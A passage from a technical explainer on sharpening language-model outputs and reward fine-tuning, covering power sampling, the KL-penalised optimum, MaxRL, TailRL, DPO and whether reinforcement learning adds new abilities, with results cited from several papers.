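and otherwise keeps the old one. Here q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current draft is y. The q terms compensate for the fact that the rewriting procedure proposes some drafts more often than others.

If the original model does the rewriting at a temperature of 1, the ratio simplifies to [Q(y′)/Q(y)]^(α−1). With α = 4, the program always accepts a rewrite that is more probable than the current draft and has a 1 in 8 chance of accepting one that is half as probable. Occasionally accepting a less probable draft lets the program move on from a mediocre one. After enough rewrites, the drafts follow the power distribution.

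Long texts would need too many rewrites from scratch, so Karan and Du build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and attempt ten rewrites after each block. They used α = 4 and sampled the model's proposals at a temperature of 1/4. They compared the results with those of the same models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, on MATH problems with known answers. MATH500 is a set of 500 other MATH problems, and HumanEval is the set of 164 programming exercises on which OpenAI tested Codex.

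| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 40.0% | 21.3% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 50.8% | 73.2% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 40.6% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics without an answer key, and did better on programming, which the GRPO training did not cover. But a low temperature alone accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained with the Qwen model on MATH500. Its lead of almost 60 points over GRPO with Phi on HumanEval is also misleading, because GRPO training made Phi worse at programming.

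The method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers of 679 tokens, the average length on MATH500. This multiple grows in proportion to answer length, so at the same settings, an answer ten times as long would require about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling at that length.

### What the samplers really do

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that these gains do not come from sampling the power distribution. When they ran the rewriting method for 400 steps, it increasingly got stuck at large α, accepting few rewrites except those that raised the probability. They also examined a faster method, sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many candidates at once and periodically replaces low-weight candidates with copies of high-weight ones. In one run with 64 candidates, the final answers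 had only six distinct beginnings.

The team then tried a much simpler procedure that isn't designed to match the power distribution. It extends 16 candidates at once and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for sequential Monte Carlo and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, it scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower than sequential Monte Carlo across three models. But generating whole answers and choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token did slightly better than sequential Monte Carlo on GPQA.

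Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more closely than the samplers do. On MATH500, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 75.4% at a low temperature to 78.4%, and on GPQA it improved from 35.1% to 41.0%. Phi-3.5-mini gained less on MATH500 from fine-tuning than from sequential Monte Carlo. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into giving answers that were far too short.

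That collapse is the same problem as the empty translation. In the earlier example with 5,000 acceptable translations, the power distribution raises the probability of the empty one from 0.1% to 11% at α = 4 and to 76% at α = 6. The samplers avoid such outputs because they never get close to their target distribution, just as beam search avoided empty translations by failing to find them. A more accurate sampler therefore may not always give better answers.

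### Sharpening before a vote

Some users sample several answers and take the most common one. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) shows that sharpening can make the most common answer wrong even when it raises the total probability of correct outputs.

The power distribution reweights complete solutions, and several solutions can reach the same answer. Suppose three derivations of the correct answer have a probability of 0.15 each, one derivation of a wrong answer has 0.25, and the remaining probability is scattered over many other answers. A vote over many samples from the original model would pick the correct answer, which has a total probability of 0.45. Under the power distribution with α = 4, the wrong answer is more likely, because its single derivation has more than twice the combined weight of the three correct ones.

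Yang and colleagues drew eight solutions per problem and weighted each vote by Q(y)^(α−1) to estimate the vote under the power distribution from ordinary samples. With α = 4, the weighted vote did worse than an unweighted vote in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, accuracy on a set of olympiad mathematics problems fell from 34.1% with the unweighted vote to 15.7% with the weighted one, which was below the 21.5% accuracy of a single random solution.

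The size of the effect also varies greatly from problem to problem. If two solutions differ by 5 nats in log-probability, their weights at α = 4 differ by a factor of e^15, or about 3 million, so the more probable solution effectively decides the vote. If they differ by 0.1 nats, the factor is only 1.35. Yang and colleagues therefore base the weights on each solution's rank among the eight instead of its log-probability, and stop increasing them near the top. The rank-based weights beat the unweighted vote in five of the nine cases and tied in one, and their largest loss was 1.0 point. They avoid most of the harm done by the log-probability weights but improve little on the unweighted vote.

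### Moving the cost into training

A developer can do the computation for sharpening once, during training, instead of repeating it for every question. Huang and colleagues did this by fine-tuning models on their own most probable answers. They proved that the method works if the original model gives those answers enough probability for sampling to find them. They also proved that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can, in theory, relax this requirement.

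Tomihari and Sato used the rewriting sampler to answer 500 training problems and fine-tuned the same model on the results. At a low temperature, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 72.2% of MATH500 attempts. The original model scored 68.3% at the same temperature and 71.4% with power sampling. The fine-tuned model thus matched the sampler with only the compute per answer of ordinary generation, though the original model already reached most of that accuracy at a low temperature.

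*Sharpen Without Search* (Potraghloo, Azizi et al., 2026) found larger gains from training the model, without an answer key, on answers it writes as it learns. At each step, the model extends 16 candidate answers in blocks of 64 tokens, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each block. Sequential Monte Carlo drops weak candidates and copies strong ones. Training then raises the probability of the finished answers, giving more weight to those the power distribution favours.

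On 250 MATH500 problems, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 66.8% correctly with one low-temperature answer per problem and 79.2% with the 16-candidate sampler. After training, it answered 78.4% correctly with one answer per problem, achieving 94% of the sampler's gain. Training only on mathematics questions also raised HumanEval scores by 3.5 to 5.3 points across four models, although one result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was within the margin of error.

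When a candidate finishes early, Potraghloo and colleagues keep lowering its weight at the average rate of the unfinished ones, so stopping early brings no advantage. This may be part of why their training did not collapse as Talwar and colleagues' did, but the two teams also used different models and losses, which could explain the difference.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also unusually easy to improve. Potraghloo and colleagues note that its scores rise even after training with rewards unrelated to correctness. Gains on other models are therefore more convincing. At a temperature of 1, their method raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 65.5% to 78.3% on MATH500, but raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only 3.3 points. Llama also needed an extra term in the loss to stop it from concentrating on too few answers.

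Lowering the temperature takes little compute and gives some indication of the gains to expect. It improved the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.9 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only 0.6, and the Qwen model also gained far more from training. But this test can miss some gains. A lower temperature made no difference for deepseek-math-7b-rl, which its developers had already trained with verified rewards, while the new method added 4.4 points.

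### What happens to rare correct answers

Some researchers think that RLVR mostly sharpens the base model, and Karan and Du designed their sampler partly to test how much sharpening alone could achieve. On MATH500, the sampler's pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1 and matched the original model's at large k. The sampler raised the accuracy of single answers without a visible loss of variety.

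That result may depend on the sampler not fully reaching its target distribution. When Talwar and colleagues trained a model to match the power distribution more closely, pass@k fell as α rose towards 4. At α = 1.5, though, it was higher than the original model's at large k. Mild sharpening can raise the probability of a correct answer that is fairly probable but not the most probable, as in the second row of the table of worked cases.

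Sharpening helps much less when the model gives the correct answer very little probability. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.01 and a common wrong answer has 0.10, the wrong answer is 10 times as likely, and sharpening with α = 4 makes it 10,000 times as likely. Someone with a reliable checker could find the correct answer in a few hundred ordinary samples, but would be very unlikely to find it in that many sharpened samples.

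## How reward fine-tuning moves probability

*Reward fine-tuning* uses a reward to change the model's parameters so that good outputs become likely on the first attempt. It can make a right answer more probable than a wrong one that started out ahead, which sharpening cannot do.

For each prompt, the training program draws several outputs from the current model, scores them and computes the average score. It then adjusts the parameters to raise the log-probability of outputs that scored above the average and lower that of outputs that scored below it. The program repeats this cycle many times, each time drawing outputs from the newly adjusted model. Unlike likelihood training, which needs existing text to imitate, reward fine-tuning uses only outputs the model itself produces.

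### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, a model that chooses actions is a *policy*, and the rule for adjusting it is the *policy gradient*. For one prompt, the expected reward is

J = Σ Q(y) r(y)

Write ∇ for the derivatives with respect to the model's parameters. The rewards do not depend on the parameters, so ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇Q(y). This sum covers every possible output, but ∇Q(y) equals Q(y) ∇log Q(y), so we can rewrite it as

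∇J = Σ Q(y) r(y) ∇log Q(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own samples, so a program can estimate it by drawing a few outputs and averaging r(y) ∇log Q(y) over them. This method is called REINFORCE. The reward does not have to be differentiable, as Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) point out in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, so it can be a BLEU score or the result of a test suite.

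Subtracting a constant b from every reward makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. The subtracted term, Σ Q(y) b ∇log Q(y), is b times the gradient of Σ Q(y), and that gradient is zero because the sum is always 1. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that this constant, called the *baseline*, must not depend on the reward it is subtracted from. A common choice is the average reward of the other samples.

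Because of the factor Q(y), an output contributes in proportion to its current probability. Suppose that each of the three outcomes in the earlier programming exercise has its own logit. The gradient for each logit is then the outcome's probability times its reward minus the average reward of 0.055, with the subtraction done first.

| Outcome | Probability | Reward minus average | Push on the logit |
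|---|---|---|---|
| Program fails | 0.90 | −0.055 | −0.0495 |
| Handles half the cases | 0.09 | +0.445 | +0.0401 |
| Fully correct | 0.01 | +0.945 | +0.0095 |

The gradient pushes up half-working programs about four times as strongly as fully correct ones, even though half-working programs earn less reward. If we follow this gradient in tiny steps, the share of fully correct programs rises from 1% to about 2.3%, then falls to about 1.5% while half-working programs grow to about 95% of the output. The share of fully correct programs climbs towards 100% only after that. A run that stops too early therefore ends with a model that nearly always writes half-working programs. In a real network the outcomes share parameters, so the path will differ, but the same imbalance is present at every step.

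### Early results in translation

Ranzato and colleagues wanted to train text generators directly on the metric used to evaluate them. They couldn't start from a random model, because nearly all random sentences get no reward. Their method, MIXER, starts from a model trained by likelihood and gradually moves from the log-loss to REINFORCE. On summarization, translation and image captioning, greedy decoding from a model trained with MIXER did at least as well as beam search from a model trained without it, and was at least ten times faster than beam search with a beam of ten.

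In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned where such gains come from. They simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, starting from the logits of a trained translation model. The correct token earned a reward of 2, the other tokens among the ten most probable earned 1, and the rest earned 0. REINFORCE made the correct token the most probable within 100,000 steps only if that token started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed in a million steps. In a real translation model, the correct token ranked fourth or lower in about half the cases where the model's first choice was wrong.

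Choshen and colleagues also trained a German-to-English model with BLEU as the reward, which raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they gave every output a reward of 1 instead, the score rose to 30.72. The true gradient of a constant reward is zero, but each training step still raises the probability of the sampled token, which was usually already likely. The model's distributions became more peaked, and this alone may have improved the translations.

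Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that the reward matters when the model has something new to learn. They took a model trained on one collection of texts and rewarded it for translating another.

| Training on the new texts | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 22.62 |
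| BLEU reward, average reward as baseline | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, five samples compared with each other | 27.08 |
| Log-loss on reference translations | 29.38 |

When reward training used the same dataset as the original training, the best method gained only about 0.6 points. Sampling at a higher temperature during training also moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks, so improbable tokens can rise if the program samples them often enough. This counters the claim that the reward is irrelevant, but a method that learns from samples still learns slowly about outputs it rarely draws, as the simulation showed. The last row also shows that imitating good reference outputs, where they exist, can work better than training on rewards.

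### The optimum with a KL penalty

A model that maximises expected reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. It gains nothing by keeping a variety of them, so writing one correct program every time is as good as writing a thousand different ones. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If Q₀ is that original model and β is a positive number, the new objective is

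Σ Q(y) r(y) − β KL(Q||Q₀)

Its optimum has a simple form. Define a target distribution

Q*(y) = Q₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that this target is optimal. Substituting the definition of Q* into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(Q||Q*)

The first term does not depend on Q. The second is never positive and is zero only when Q equals Q*, so Q* is the best possible model. Tan and colleagues used the same relation to explain why probability and quality trade off in models trained on preferences.

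For the programming exercise with β = 0.185, the factor e^(r/β) is 1 for a failing program, about 15 for a half-working one and about 223 for a fully correct one.

| Outcome | Original model | Weight after multiplying | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program fails | 90% | 0.90 | 20% |
| Handles half the cases | 9% | 1.34 | 30% |
| Fully correct | 1% | 2.23 | 50% |

The expected reward rises from 0.055 to about 0.65, and the optimum lies about 2 nats of KL from the original model. A smaller β would allow a larger change.

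The success rate after fine-tuning still depends on the original success rate. If the original model wrote a fully correct program once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise failed, the same β would raise its success rate to only 2.2%. Reaching 50% would require lowering β to about 0.109.

Outputs with equal rewards keep their relative proportions. If the original model writes one correct program twice as often as another, so does the optimal model. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the original model's distribution restricted to its highest-scoring outputs. A user could get the same distribution by sampling the original model and keeping only those outputs. In this idealised case, training does the selection in advance, while best-of-N does it again for every prompt.

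### Posterior or decision-maker

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) treats the formula for Q* as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, the factor e^(r/β) is the evidence, and Q* is the posterior. If r is the logarithm of the probability that a program passes a review, and β = 1, then Q* is exactly the original model's distribution over programs, given that they pass.

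A network usually can't represent the posterior Q* exactly, so training minimises KL(Q||Q*) to bring the model's distribution Q as close to it as possible. Statisticians call this *variational inference*. On this reading, the KL penalty helps define the goal, and choosing a target distribution is a separate problem from reaching it. Both training and filtering samples can approximate the target.

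One objection is that many users want the model to choose a good output, rather than sample faithfully from a posterior. At β = 0.185, a fifth of the programs still fail, so a user who asks for one program may get a broken one. Someone who wants ten different ideas could reward variety directly, instead of hoping that closeness to web text will supply it. On this view, the penalty is a practical way to keep the model exploring and stop it from changing too fast.

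The objection seems right when the reward is a reliable test suite, since there is little reason to keep failing programs in the distribution. But staying near the original distribution has value of its own if the reward is only a rough measure of quality, or if the model's purpose is to predict text accurately.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the equivalence but notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL distance. Proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm for such training, also limits how much the model can change at each step. A real run may therefore end up some distance from the Q* that its β defines.

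### Training on samples from the target

Minimising KL(Q||Q*), the reverse, mode-seeking direction, requires samples from a model that changes during training. In *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) instead minimise KL(Q*||Q) by drawing outputs from the target and training on them with the ordinary log-loss.

Their target is built around a reference output y_ref from the data:

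Q*(y) = e^(r(y, y_ref)/τ) / Z

This formula has no original model because it comes from a reward objective with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. The reward is minus the number of edits needed to turn y into the reference. The program can then sample from the target by picking a number of edits and making that many random changes to the reference. The temperature τ controls how many changes are typical, and τ = 0 gives ordinary likelihood training.

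The method lowered the error rate on a speech-recognition test from 22.2% to 19.9%. It worked best there at a temperature of 0.9, at which almost every training target contained errors, often five to nine in a sequence of 20 sounds. The method also raised average BLEU on English-to-French translation from 36.50 to 36.91. Norouzi and colleagues attribute the gains to the new target, which gives some credit to outputs that are nearly right.

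The method avoids the main weakness of REINFORCE because it does not depend on the model producing a good output. But it needs a target distribution that can be sampled with little computation. Making random edits to a sentence is easy, but sampling programs in proportion to how many tests they pass requires first finding some that pass.

### Groups without a success

The formula for Q* describes where training would end if it could average over all outputs, but real training averages over small groups. GRPO, the algorithm that Karan and Du used for comparison, draws a group of samples for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A related algorithm, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other samples in the group and does not divide.

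In the programming exercise, 92% of groups of eight (0.99^8) contain no fully correct program. In 43% of groups, all eight programs fail, so their rewards are identical and there is nothing to reinforce. Another 49% contain at least one half-working program but no fully correct one, and the update then makes half-working programs more likely. Only the remaining 8% provide direct evidence that a reward of 1 is possible.

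A run that returns to this exercise 13 times will produce, on average, about one group with a fully correct program. At a success probability of 0.0001, it would have to return about 1,250 times. Progress on other exercises may raise the probability in the meantime, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. But the probability may also fall if training on common half-solutions crowds out the rare full ones.

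### Maximising the log of the success rate

One remedy is to give more weight to prompts on which the model rarely succeeds. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1, and let p be the probability of success on a prompt. Expected-reward training follows ∇p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) instead maximises log p, whose gradient is ∇p/p. A prompt with a 1% success rate then counts 100 times as much as it would under expected reward, and one with a 50% success rate counts twice as much.

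The new objective, MaxRL, has a close connection to pass@k. The gradient of 1 − (1 − p)^k is k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p. Dividing by k and summing over all k from 1 upwards gives a geometric series that adds up to ∇p/p, so

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Expected-reward training keeps only the first term in the series expansion of the log success probability. MaxRL optimizes the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for every k, with the weights 1/k given by that expansion.

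MaxRL's gradient, which is the policy gradient divided by p, equals the average of ∇log Q(y) over correct outputs alone. MaxRL is therefore likelihood training on the model's own correct answers. To estimate this gradient from a group of N samples with K successes, the program sums ∇log Q(y) over the successes and divides by K, where REINFORCE would divide by N. A single success in a group of 16 thus gets 16 times the weight it would get under REINFORCE. If K is zero, the program makes no update.

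Because of those empty groups, the estimator does not follow the full series. Tajwar and colleagues prove that on average it follows exactly the first N terms, which gives ∇p a weight of (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p. Drawing more samples in REINFORCE only reduces the noise, but in MaxRL it also brings the objective closer to log p. The table compares the weights, assuming very large groups for GRPO.

| Success probability | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 samples | Exact log p |
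|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO also favours hard prompts, but it gives the same extra weight to very easy ones, where there is little left to gain.

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where the exact likelihood is available for comparison. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely followed ordinary cross-entropy training, while REINFORCE made almost no progress when the initial success rate was low. They then trained a small transformer on a million mazes. RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16.

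On larger models, MaxRL's advantage was mostly in repeated sampling. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem, and tested both on four benchmarks. MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's. At large k, MaxRL beat both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same chance of success.

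The gains can take time to appear. On GSM8K, with a fixed set of problems and a 360-million-parameter model, GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL was slower at first, overtook them after about 30 passes and was still improving at 50. A developer with little compute might reasonably have chosen GRPO.

Developers who know how many samples their users will draw can train for that number instead. Takashiro and colleagues maximise the expected best reward among K samples. They credit each sample with the amount by which its reward exceeds the best of K − 1 others, and use a baseline to make the credits in each group sum to zero. Their method's pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks was higher than that of PKPO, an earlier method without this baseline, by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

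When K is fixed at 16 and rewards are right-or-wrong, the weight on ∇p is 13.8 when p is 1%, but only 0.0005 when p is 50%. Training therefore nearly stops raising the success rate on a prompt once half the samples succeed, so someone who draws only one sample still fails about half the time.

### Every threshold at once

MaxRL requires every output to be classed as either a success or a failure. For the programming exercise, a developer could count only fully correct programs as successes, but the model would then learn nothing from half-working ones. If half-working programs also counted as successes, the model would get no extra reward for fully correct ones. The TailRL method of Ramasubramanian and colleagues avoids this choice by applying the logarithm at every threshold for success.

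Expected reward is the area under the staircase of probabilities described at the start. For rewards between 0 and 1, TailRL takes the logarithm of the staircase's height before computing the area:

∫ log Pr[r(y) > t] dt, for thresholds t from 0 to 1

For the exercise, the TailRL objective is 0.5 × log 0.10 + 0.5 × log 0.01, or about −3.45. The other model from that example has the same expected reward, but its TailRL objective is minus infinity because it never earns a reward of 1.

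The logarithm also changes which improvements are worth most. Turning one failing program in 100 into a fully correct one raises the expected reward by 0.01, and so does turning two failing programs in 100 into half-working ones. The TailRL objective rises by 0.39 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

To estimate the gradient, the training algorithm gives out one unit of credit at each threshold and splits that unit equally among the samples that score above the threshold. Suppose a group of eight contains five failing programs, two half-working ones and one fully correct one. For thresholds below 0.5, three programs share the credit, so each receives 0.5/3, or 0.17. Above 0.5, the fully correct program receives all the credit, which adds 0.5 and brings its total to 0.67. Once the group average is subtracted, its credit is 13 times that of a half-working program, compared with 3 times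 under ordinary rewards.

As in MaxRL, larger groups bring TailRL's estimate closer to the full objective. TailRL's gradient is also a mixture with weights 1/k, but it mixes the gradients of best-of-k rewards. The two methods are identical when all rewards are 0 or 1.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues designed four experiments around rare high rewards:

- **Drawing a box around an object in a photograph.** The reward is the overlap with the correct box. TailRL with 16 samples per image did better than GRPO and RLOO with 1,024.
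- **Finding the shortest path through a maze.** The initial models succeeded between 0.01% and about 1% of the time. GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably from the weakest ones, whereas TailRL did. When the initial success rate was higher, the methods performed about equally well.
- **Clicking on the right part of a screen.** TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1. With the larger of two models, which has 7 billion parameters, TailRL needed 4 attempts to match RLOO's success rate with 1,024.
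- **Speeding up slow programs.** The reward is the speed-up if the new program is correct, and zero if it is not.

In the last task, a model can earn a reward of 1 by copying the original program, which is safe but useless. At the start, 74.4% of the rewrites by Qwen3-1.7B were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original, so more than 98% of their programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was on average no faster. TailRL produced more incorrect programs, but its average reward was 2.92, and the best of 1,024 attempts ran on average 7.7 times as fast as the original.

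TailRL's average reward was almost three times that of copying, so copying is a poor solution even by expected reward, and the objective of GRPO and RLOO did not favour it. Both methods reinforced outputs with the common moderate reward and then stopped sampling the rare ones with high rewards, much as the simplified programming exercise spent a long phase producing half-working programs. This is the clearest evidence that weighting rare successes can matter, but it comes from the method's own developers and from a task with an unusually attractive shortcut. TailRL was also still improving when the fixed training budget ran out.

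None of these objectives helps with a group with no reward above zero. They make better use of a rare success once the program has found it, and they reduce the risk of losing it.

### Why not more likelihood training?

Many rewards are themselves learned by likelihood, as when developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of outputs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why anyone uses a reward model instead of training the generator on the choices directly. The reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what is in the choices, and sampling from the generator adds none, so direct training should work at least as well.

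The usual reward model gives the probability that a person prefers output y₁ to y₂ as

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

At the KL-penalised optimum, r(y) equals β log [Q*(y)/Q₀(y)] plus a constant. The constant cancels when we subtract one reward from another, so we can use the generator's log-probabilities in place of the reward. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, trains the generator this way. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO produces the same model as training a reward model first and then optimising the generator against it, if the possible reward models and the possible generators correspond exactly and each stage finds its optimum.

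In practice, the detour works better. The team trained small open models from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for both routes so that only the data differed. The direct route trained the generator on the human choices. For the detour, they trained a reward model on those same choices, drew 25 summaries per post from the generator, and then trained the generator on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the detour's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this gap stayed about the same when they used less preference data.

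They tested several explanations:

- If the generator simply needed more training samples, adding posts should have helped. Nearly tripling the data made almost no difference.
- If reward models benefited from a wider range of data, the advantage should have vanished when all the summaries came from one model. It did not.
- If reward models were better at judging unfamiliar outputs, that could explain the gap, and they were. But they were also better on familiar ones, which itself needed explaining.

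The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple rule takes fewer examples to learn, so the reward model can learn to judge well from a limited number of choices. Reinforcement learning then searches only the generators that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas direct training searches all generators. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the generator picked out good summaries almost as well as one the size of the generator.

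The explanation also predicts that the detour through a reward model should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. For two-word summaries, which need little planning, the detour improved results by at most about 1 percentage point. In the second case, they rewarded summaries for overlapping with a hidden reference. A judge would have to know the reference to score the summaries, and could then simply write it out. The detour gave no improvement here, although further direct training still gave a little, so the scores had not reached their ceiling.

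These are sensible tests, and the predictions held. But the tests cover only summarization with small models, and two-word summaries differ from full ones in more than how hard they are to judge. Swamy and colleagues describe the result as a failure to refute the explanation.

The puzzle is also narrower than the question of why reward training works in general. When the reward comes from running a program or checking a proof, each result can provide information that was not in the training data. For example, a model may have been trained by likelihood on thousands of correct programs that don't show whether the program it just wrote runs.

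## Whether reward fine-tuning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

Reward fine-tuning trains a model on its own outputs. Some researchers conclude that it only makes the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Others report that models solved problems after training that they had never solved before.

### What counts as a new ability

Every text has some probability, so a solution can be out of reach only for a given number of samples. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the model before and after training by drawing a fixed number of samples, k, per problem from each. Problems that only the trained model solves count as *expansion*, and problems that only the original model solves count as *shrinkage*.

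If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two, the problem will almost certainly count as newly solved at k = 256 samples, but almost certainly not at k = 10 million. Someone who can draw only 256 samples has, for practical purposes, gained an ability.

Chance also moves problems between the two lists. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, 256 samples contain no solution 37% of the time. In a comparison between this model and an identical copy, the problem would appear as expansion in 23% of trials and as shrinkage in another 23%. A few newly solved problems are therefore weak evidence of expansion unless the trained model lost far fewer than it gained.

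### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the mathematics comparisons used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters and versions of them trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. The team gave both versions of each model the same prompts, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

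The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models' pass@k rose faster as k increased, and they overtook the trained models on every benchmark between tens and hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The 7-billion-parameter model's results on Minerva explain the difference, since training increased both the number of problems it solved nearly every time and the number it never solved.

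To check whether correct answers were lucky, the team read each model's solutions to the GSM8K problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Each model had 25 such problems. At least one solution was sound for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. On AIME 2024, the base model reasoned soundly on five of the six rarely solved problems that the team could judge. These numbers are small, but the programming results follow the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass its tests by luck.

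Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. On two AIME problems, the perplexity of these solutions was as low as that of the base model's own more typical ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one step that the base model takes only once in 10,000 attempts raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only about 1%.

With the usual adjustments, the base model still outperformed the trained model at large k. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms performed similarly. Drawing 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, as did sampling the trained model at a higher temperature. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

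In *distillation*, by contrast, developers fine-tune a model on solutions written by a stronger one, the teacher. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, stayed clearly above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. Distillation is ordinary likelihood training, but its data contain solutions that the student would rarely or never have written.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples per problem. These problems were not very hard for it, though, since a single sample was right 23.5% of the time on average.

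The same team examined a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Training had mostly strengthened features for formatting, such as breaks between steps. Before training, the model put its answer in the required wrapper 9.2% of the time and got credit for 5.0% of the problems. After training, these figures rose to 53.3% and 17.5%. Boosting the same features in the model from before this training gave 60.0% and 19.2%, so much of the apparent gain in reasoning came from better formatting. Longer training improved more than formatting, as accuracy with formatting ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 further steps.

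Popular benchmarks also leave little room for training to expand the set of problems a model can solve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that many base models already solve nearly every problem in MATH500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 samples.

### Starting from zero successes

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for new abilities on tasks where the starting model fails completely. One task in their DELTA benchmark adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test puzzles with 128 samples each, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000. After reinforcement learning on 742 other puzzles of the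 same kind, it solved all 100.

Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward failed on this task, because a group in which every program fails gives no signal. The team then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Learning started but stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. They next used this partial reward only as a warm-up and switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed, and then the rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

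Each step used 768 programs, so those 450 steps produced about 346,000. Even at a success rate of one in 10,000, about 35 of them would be correct and could be reinforced. The training run was a far larger search than the test of the original model, and the warm-up had moved the search closer to working programs. At 128 samples per puzzle, the model could do the task only after training, though a sceptic could call this an extreme case of amplifying rare solutions.

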